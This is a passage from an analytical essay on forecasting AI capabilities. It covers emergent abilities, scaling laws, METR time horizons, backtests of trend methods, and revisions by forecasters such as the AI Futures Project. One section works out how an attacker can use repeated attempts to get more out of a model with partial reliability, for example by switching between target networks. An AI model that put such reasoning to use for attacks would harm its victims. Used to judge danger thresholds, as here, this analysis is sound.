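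accuracy ≈ p^L.

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right, it gets a ten-token answer fully right 0.1% of the time when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8 and 60% when p is 0.95. Its score on a 100-question test would probably be zero at first, even while p rose steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the jumps claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. The GPT-3 models improved smoothly at arithmetic when answers could earn partial credit, and even the small models scored above zero when the test had more questions.

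Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss was improving while the score stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict when the score would rise. For dangerous capabilities, an all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. If an intrusion needs ten steps and fails if any step fails, its success rate follows the same formula, and the jump is real. A forecaster can predict the jump by measuring success at each step, if the steps are known and roughly independent.

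Later experiments found that some jumps remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice tests by the probability they gave to the correct answer. This score also began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

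Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that fits both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers. For each size, they changed only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. They tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The split remained when the models were graded on a continuous score. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

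They found a similar split in real language models. They reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways, then trained each version on the same data, a tenth of which came from a multiple-choice test. Some versions never learned to give a valid answer, while others scored as well as random guessing or better. All versions of a model three times as large scored at about the level of guessing.

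A developer usually trains one frontier model at a time, so a chart of frontier models shows only one training run per generation. Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% in four successive generations, and each run's outcome is independent of the others. The chance that the ability first appears is then 10% in the first generation, 27% in the second, 38% in the third and 23% in the fourth. Even a forecaster who knew the underlying trend perfectly could be wrong about the date by a generation or two. But Zhao and colleagues worked with small or partly reset models, because training many frontier models from scratch would cost too much. Nobody knows how often identical training runs at the frontier would split, with some learning an ability and others not.

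### How often task scores follow a smooth curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study against the loss on ordinary text. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed improvement smooth enough to form a straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to interpret.

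The shape of the curve also depended on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two groups' data. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clean curve in one group's data but rose and fell in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one data set because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend appeared with a wider range.

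Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, disputed the pessimistic conclusion. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a consistent method, and found that accuracy Q on 12 popular tests followed

−log Q = A / C^α,

where C is training computation, and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counted as zero. This is the curve that the formula for all-or-nothing scores implies. If accuracy is p^L and −log p falls as a power law, −log accuracy is L times as large and falls at the same rate.

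The curve, fitted to smaller models, predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation to within an average of 2.0 percentage points. The average error for a broken scaling law with one break was 2.5 points, so its extra flexibility did not help on average, although each was more accurate on six of the 12 tests. The simpler curve's largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics.

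The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method constant and fitted only results at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their law can therefore forecast how fast an ability will improve once models measurably have it, but not when a new ability will appear. A 6.7-fold increase in computation is also only about 15 months of growth at the recent pace. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the range to about 18-fold, but it predicts a later stage of training from earlier ones.

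Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI forecast its score on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Krajewski and colleagues note that the average score followed a smooth curve even though performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale. Forecasts of an average over many tasks should therefore be more reliable than forecasts of one narrow ability. Frontier trends, however, include models from different developers with changing methods, and these conditions are much closer to those in which Lourie and colleagues found irregular curves.

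### Evidence for a break around 2024

Averaging over many tests is the idea behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a test is

σ(α · (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates models, and σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. They estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Release dates played no part in the estimates.

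The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one break, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold acceleration. Under their conversion from capability to time horizons, those slopes correspond to time horizons doubling about every 6.4 and 3.3 months.

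They also tested how soon the method could detect such a change, using simulated histories in which they knew the true trend. When the rate of progress doubled for all models, the method usually flagged the change within two to three months. More noise delayed detection far more than a smaller acceleration did. Detection took about four times as long with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline noise. The simulations used dense data, for example 600 models over ten years.

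This speed came with frequent false alarms. In artificial histories with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. The measured 1.95-fold change fell just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

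METR's time horizons strengthen the evidence for a break, since they have also doubled nearly twice as fast since 2024. But the two series share many models, and both give weight to programming. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizons, so the horizons add much less evidence than an independent test would.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. It is usually attributed to reasoning models, and every model that advanced the index's frontier after October 2024 was one. But the estimated break comes several months before the first of these models, so either the estimate is off by that much or something else started the acceleration. Forecasts also depend on the shape of the change, because a single lasting break implies a new steady pace, while a gradual acceleration implies that the pace will keep rising. These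 are hard to tell apart because two straight lines and a smooth curve can fit the same few years almost equally well.

### Arguments for speeding up and for levelling off

Because the data fit several curve shapes, forecasters turn to arguments about causes. One argument for faster-than-exponential growth rests on how the time horizon is defined. A system that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, horizons must grow faster than exponentially before then. AI that speeds up AI research could cause such growth.

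METR considers this a good argument, but it does not give a date. In the three-shapes example, the total time for infinitely many doublings is T/(1 − r), which is 40 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 80 months if each is 5% shorter, and 33 years if each is 1% shorter. It is hard to tell these cases apart using past data. According to METR, changing the equivalent setting in the AI Futures model moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. An infinite horizon also does not have to mean a sudden leap in ability, because the last small gains in reliability on very long tasks could make the measured horizon shoot up.

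The argument for a slowdown is that developers cannot keep increasing computation at the recent rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent pace of progress to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of training computation, developers can expand it quickly by shifting resources from other training. If the share is a tenth, they can expand it at most tenfold before its growth is limited to that of total computation. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It also predicts that total computation will grow more slowly after 2030, when continuing at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars.

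Some readers of the post saw early signs of this in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their older slope after o3. But under METR's alternative curves, the 80% horizons of recent models are up to twice as long, so the choice of curve could explain part of the apparent slowdown.

The strongest objection to the slowdown argument is that developers may find another method that can grow as quickly. By the post's own estimate, two years of 3.5-month doublings made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, without faster growth in computation. If one new method could produce that gain, another could too. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which gives no sign of a return to seven months, although an average over a longer period could hide a slowdown in the latest models.

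A slower exponential would also delay a crossing rather than prevent it, because horizons that double every seven months still grow more than threefold a year. A ceiling would need another cause, such as a shortage of suitable training data, or tasks that models cannot learn with any amount of training.

### Averaging over shapes

A forecaster who can't choose between shapes can combine them. In model averaging, the probability of crossing a threshold by date t is

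P(t) = w₁ · P₁(t) + w₂ · P₂(t) + …,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities under each shape, and the weights w add up to 1. Each weight starts as the forecaster's prior belief in that shape. The forecaster multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that shape, then rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1. If the data are equally probable under every shape, the weights do not change.

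Moss's dates show how much then depends on the priors. If each 95% interval comes from a bell curve, the chance of a 125-year horizon before 2031 is nearly 90% under the quadratic, about 70% under the power law and less than 1% under the exponential. A forecaster who gives the exponential a weight of 80% and splits the rest equally between the other two gets a chance of about 16%, while one who gives it 20% and splits the rest in the same way gets about 64%. The average date moves from January 2032 to September 2030, although both forecasters used the same data and fits.

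An S-curve that levels off below the threshold has no crossing date to include in the average. Giving that curve a weight of 20% would reduce each of those probabilities by a fifth and leave the average date undefined. A forecast that includes such a curve should therefore state the probability of crossing by particular dates, or the median date if the total probability of crossing exceeds one half.

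Priors also affect the results within each shape. Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date barely moved from its prior, so it just reflected the assumption. Moss did not test how the main results depend on the priors, reasoning that the data are plentiful. There are plenty of data for estimating task difficulty, but the curvature of the trend depends on a small number of models.

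New models will eventually shift the weights given to each curve shape, but waiting for them leaves less time to prepare. In the three-shapes example, the accelerating path is just over one doubling above the steady one after 18 months, which is enough for results from several well-measured models to begin to distinguish them. By that point, the tenth doubling is only eight months away on the accelerating path, compared with 22 months on the steady one.

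## How past extrapolations turned out

The interval around a fitted trend does not cover some sources of forecast error, such as a new training method, a revised test or a bug in the forecaster's code. Past forecast errors include the effects of all of these, so their typical size is a better guide than the interval to how wrong the next forecast may be, provided there are enough comparable forecasts.

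### Scoring a forecast

A backtest gives a forecasting method only early data, then scores its forecasts against later data that already exist. This avoids waiting years for results, but knowledge of later events can leak into the forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests AI forecasting systems on 287 past questions and lets them search only material published before the forecast date. It is harder to restrict what people know. Someone who designs a trend method in 2025 knows what happened in 2024 and may unintentionally choose a method that would have predicted it. Backtests therefore tend to make methods look somewhat better than they are.

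Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time and their 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless for planning if their intervals are very wide.

Forecasters do best on a proper score, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. Such a score rewards forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Without the squaring, they could expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

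Checking calibration takes many forecasts. A forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated has a 12% chance of capturing six or fewer of ten independent outcomes. A forecaster whose 80% intervals capture only 60% of outcomes in the long run has a 17% chance of capturing eight or more of the ten.

### A backtest of six trend methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research programme MATS and the evaluator Apollo Research, backtested six ways of forecasting the best score on a test. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from release date or training computation. The other four first use a straight line to predict a model's general ability from one of those inputs, then an S-curve to predict the score from that ability.

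The study measured general ability in two ways. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component of several test scores, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to forecast the second, then to the first two groups to forecast the third, and so on. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for record-setting models across six tests, in percentage points.

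| Method | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The differences between the better methods are hard to trust, because each group contained few record-setting models. Some test periods were also only two months long, and a good result over two months is weak evidence that a method will predict well over a year.

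Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, almost a year ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, they forecast 54% for models with simple supporting software and 87% for models with the best available. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. Anthropic had reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the autumn of 2025, so the higher forecast was probably too low, although the model had ten attempts at each challenge.

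Both errors are close to the 9.5 points that the backtest suggested, a better result than such short test periods gave reason to expect. The supporting software made a bigger difference than the forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple software and 62.2% with the best public version. A forecast of what attackers could do has to allow for similar software improvements.

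The third forecast shows why the width of a forecast's interval matters as well as its calibration. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, the median date for matching human experts was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide will probably contain the outcome, but it is little help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

### What trained forecasters missed

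In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests by the end of June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they predicted about 13%. The result was 50%, a level they had expected around 2025. For MMLU, the test of general knowledge, they predicted 57%, and the result was 68%. Their forecasts for the two computer-vision tests were within a few points of the results. The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, and would have been hard to predict from earlier models' scores.

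In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for the two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

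The same institute later asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters about a more dangerous ability, laboratory troubleshooting in virology. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of this ability after 2030, but testing found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, well-defined questions may not be on long-range questions about AI, and that nobody knows whether expertise in AI or in forecasting matters more. The Olympiad forecasts fit that warning, since the AI experts did better than the superforecasters, but a planner relying on either group would have been unprepared.

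### Two forecasts of the time horizon

Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.8 doublings short. The 8-hour figure was a scenario rather than a median forecast, so the miss is little evidence about calibration. It still led ryan_greenblatt to lower the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

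The new forecast soon looked too slow. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but ryan_greenblatt suspected that the release of o3 had brought a one-off jump, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that pace would give just under 5 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours.

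Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was also too low. By March, Cotra expected a true horizon of over 100 hours, far above the January forecast's 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra based the revision on the noisy 12-hour estimate and on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks thought to take people more than eight hours.

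METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. At that pace, horizons would reach about 60 hours by the end of December if the calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly 100 if it starts from Opus 4.6. By this rough check, the January median of 24 hours looks too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4. Most of the error was in the growth rate, since the median implied a doubling about every 5.7 months.

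A forecast can also fail when someone applies a trend measured on one set of tasks to another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on software tasks whose results are easy to check now seem about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected them to be about four times as long. Even a correct forecast of METR's measure would have badly underestimated what models could do on the easy-to-check tasks.

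### The AI Futures revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The milestones differ between rows of the table, so only the two dates within a row are comparable.

| Revision | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, with the model's median settings | January 2027 | December 2031 |
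| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, earliest of the group's medians | Around the end of 2028 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that would be worth more to a company than all the best human researchers working without AI.

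Most of the five-year delay in December 2025 came from changes to the model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), about two years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added about a year, as did accounting for the computation that experiments need. Revised parameters added the last year. Of that, 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the whole delay, came from new data showing that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

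New data had a larger effect on the forecasts in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added three recent models, switched to METR's newer suite of tasks, and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. But Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, reduced the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. That means 1.6 fewer doublings, which at a steady four months each accounts for about six months of his forecast's total shift of about a year and a half. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount without that change.

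Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded the group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category, but averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation, which they thought deserved less weight. By July 2026, further data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

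In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo became more confident because these methods and the time-horizon method gave almost the same date for an automated coder. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Kokotajlo chose the settings for all three. The update includes a note that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

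Less than three months later, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted the estimate as a speed-up of 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Using the existing model but keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, they got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Other methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

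New evidence caused most of this revision, but the size of the change still depended on the model. Lifland and colleagues selected the rare simulations that matched a surprising observation, so their result relied on the model's untested description of unlikely futures. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They could not establish why the model had been wrong.

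None of the milestones has been reached, so these revisions measure differences between forecasts rather than errors. They still show the danger of allowing for unknown mistakes in only one direction. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible flaws in the model and shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. Only Kokotajlo's adjustment allowed for the earlier dates that the evidence of 2026 pointed towards.

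### Do the errors lean one way?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Many of the largest known forecasting errors were in this direction. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI was close on spending and the price of computation, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 4-fold improvement and the actual rate a 240-fold one. The 30% estimate came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an old image-recognition system, and progress at the frontier was much faster.

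Sarma and colleagues also report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way their average forecast will move, because they should already have made any change they expect. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecasters reacted too slowly to the evidence.

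In 2025, by contrast, progress fell short of both *AI 2027* and ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario. Forecasters then underestimated it again in 2026. Two runs of underestimates and one of overestimates are too few to establish a general bias. But the largest errors were underestimates, which is a reason to give early arrival more probability than a fitted curve would. The date ranges from Pimpale and colleagues instead had longer tails toward later dates.

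Published articles can make forecasts seem to fail more often than they do, because people are more likely to write about a remarkable miss than an ordinary success. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts are badly wrong, and that forecasters publish articles on half of those but only a tenth of the others. Readers then see ten bad forecasts and eight good ones, so the failure rate looks like 56% instead of 20%.

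Underestimates are also more likely to be reported because people can spot them sooner. If a forecast says that horizons will reach 24 hours by December, the release of a strong model in March can show that it was too low, but nobody can know that it was too high until December. Contests avoid both problems if the organisers fix the questions in advance and publish every result on the planned date. Grading a whole scenario also helps, although the result still depends on which predictions are included. The August update to the *AI 2027* grades, for example, dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025.

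Many forecasts also rely on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people reconsidered their forecasts after METR's November report. If that report is mistaken, their new forecasts may all be wrong.

### An interval made from past errors

To turn past errors into an interval, a forecaster first expresses them in the same unit and for the same length of forecast. Suppose that nine earlier one-year forecasts of the time horizon missed by the following numbers of doublings, where a plus sign means that the actual horizon was longer than the forecast:

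−0.9, −0.5, −0.2, +0.1, +0.3, +0.6, +0.8, +1.2, +1.9.

The new forecast is that horizons will double three times in a year, from 16 hours to 128. Adding the smallest and largest errors gives a range of 2.1 to 4.9 doublings, or about 69 to 480 hours. If growth is steady, horizons would reach 128 hours after about 7 months at the fast end and 17 months at the slow end.

The range from the smallest to the largest of the nine past errors is an 80% interval for the next one. If the next error comes from the same process as the earlier nine, each of the ten is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has a one in ten chance of exceeding all the others. It has the same chance of falling below them all. The range of n past errors contains the next one with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). The method does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, but it needs 39 past errors to give a 95% interval.

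It assumes that the errors are separate trials, but errors in forecasts of AI progress often aren't. Cotra's January forecast and ryan_greenblatt's 170-day doubling time both implied about 2.1 doublings a year, about 1.2 below the 3.3 that METR reported in November. Both were too low because they gave weight to the slower long-run pace, so they count as little more than one trial.

If the nine errors in the example came from only three episodes, they might provide about as much information as three independent errors. The range from the smallest to the largest of three errors contains the next one only half the time. To get an 80% interval, the forecaster would have to extend the range beyond the worst errors on record, but could not tell from those errors how far to extend it.

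## Why a rising score is not yet a danger

Even with a perfect forecast of a test score, we could not predict when AI will become dangerous unless we knew which score marks that point. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows which score that is.

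### The unknown threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object that nobody knows what a given height of the line means in practice. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Anyone can extend a straight trend in perplexity, but nobody can tell how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess without running it. They argue that nobody can know in advance which point on the graph is the one where AI becomes able to kill everyone. They add that better algorithms can make the graph irrelevant.

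Their argument has four premises:

1. A trend forecasts a number on a scale.
2. Danger depends on what an AI system can do in the world.
3. Nobody can work out from the number what the system will be able to do.
4. People can therefore find out only by running the system.

Testing a system for a dangerous capability is often safe, which limits the argument. An evaluator can build a copy of a company's network and see whether a model breaks in, or ask novices to produce a harmless virus with a model's help. The forecaster can then extrapolate success on that test instead of perplexity, with a certain level of success as the threshold. This gives advance warning only if success rises gradually.

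The argument is much stronger for the ability to kill everyone. There are no past cases to learn from, and a fully realistic test would cause the catastrophe. Evaluators can test parts of such an ability, but nobody knows which combination of parts would be enough. This is a reason to distrust precise dates, but it isn't reassuring, since the threshold could be just above the present level.

A forecaster who can put limits on the threshold can still estimate a range of dates. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon between one working month and three working years. That is a 36-fold range, or 5.2 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, not knowing the threshold adds about 19 months of uncertainty to the date. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that for the worst dangers, nobody can justify even such wide limits.

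### What a 50% success rate is worth

The level that matters also depends on how often the system has to succeed. METR's best-known figures are for a 50% success rate, which Marcus calls a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. According to Epoch AI, real-world tasks often require success rates of 95% or more. But a 50% success rate may be more than enough for an attacker who can try again.

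If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if failures use few resources and do not alert the victim, and if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. An attacker who would be caught after one failure needs a high chance of success on the first attempt.

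Under METR's success curve, being able to retry could greatly increase the length of tasks on which a model is useful to an attacker. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.8, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success in a single attempt can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 24 minutes. With ten independent attempts, the attacker needs only a 26% success rate on each, which the model reaches on tasks of about 60 hours, roughly 150 times as long.

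In practice, attempts at the same task are far from independent, so retrying helps less than the formula implies. GPT-5, for instance, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of around two hours and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the rest, ten attempts at a randomly chosen task would give a 67% chance of at least one success. More attempts would hardly help, because the remaining failures are on tasks that the model never completes.

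The table compares this case with independent attempts and with a smoother spread of difficulty, in which two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5. In all three, a single attempt has a 50% chance of success.

| Attempts at one task | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | A third of tasks always fail, a third always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 63% | 58% |
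| 5 | 97% | 75% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82% | 67% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 94% | 67% |

To reach a 95% chance, the attacker needs 5 attempts if they are independent, but about 127 if the correlation is 0.5.

Attackers can avoid much of this correlation by changing targets. A criminal who wants money from any company can abandon a network that the model cannot enter and try another, so the attempts are closer to independent. A spy who needs one particular network has to overcome whatever makes it hard to enter. A given success rate may therefore endanger the public long before it endangers any one well-defended target.

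For an attacker with only one attempt, the relevant figure might be a 99% horizon, which present test sets cannot measure. If a model passes all n tasks of a given length, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it succeeds at least 99% of the time would therefore take about 300 tasks of that length with no failures, in line with METR's estimate. The whole 1.1 suite has only 228 tasks. With 30 tasks in a range of lengths, the test could establish a success rate of about 90% at best. Repeating the same tasks would add little, because the aim is to find the unusual kinds of tasks on which the model fails. METR adds that a test set that is not varied and realistic enough could miss those tasks altogether.

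In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox answers the complaint about reliability by pointing out that 80% horizons have also grown exponentially. If the slope of the success curve stays the same from model to model, a stricter standard delays crossing a threshold by a fixed time. With a slope of 0.8, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the crossing by 2.5 doublings, or 9 months at the recent pace. Requiring 99% delays it by 8.3 doublings, or about 30 months. The 30-month figure is much less reliable because it depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

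### Test tasks and real work

A forecast can also be wrong because a model does worse at real work than on tests. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this error is very large. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons, then compared these with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario gave horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

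Naam's conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, implying about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, implying about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. A growing gap is a more serious problem for forecasters, because it means both the slope and the level are wrong for real work.

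One of the three replies from critics that Naam records is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from other tests rather than measured by METR, and it is above the 16 hours at which METR considers its 1.1 suite unreliable. An error in the conversion could therefore account for part of the gap. Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam answers that outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

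The third reply, that some of the tasks are impossible, could explain a good deal. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, whereas test designers try to remove such tasks. Suppose that 15% of real tasks are impossible at every length. A model must then succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a slope of 0.8, this makes its 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter, but its 50% horizon only about 1.6 times shorter, although its ability is unchanged. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon at all.

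The 50% horizon is therefore a fairer basis for comparison, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of it. Naam's data came from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these success rates from it for work without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
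|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon from the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. So whether progress looks fast or nearly stalled depends on the success rate chosen. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable. The 80% figures also lie outside the range of the data, though they are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio.

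The way OpenAI counts successes may also widen the gap. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Some may have stepped in to save time or because they had changed their minds, when the agent would have finished anyway. Counting every intervention as a failure therefore understates what the agent could do alone. The task lengths are also estimates. If they reflect how long an employee who knows the project would take, they will be shorter than the times METR records for outsiders.

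Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warned that its figures can't separate such changes in delegation from changes in capability. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

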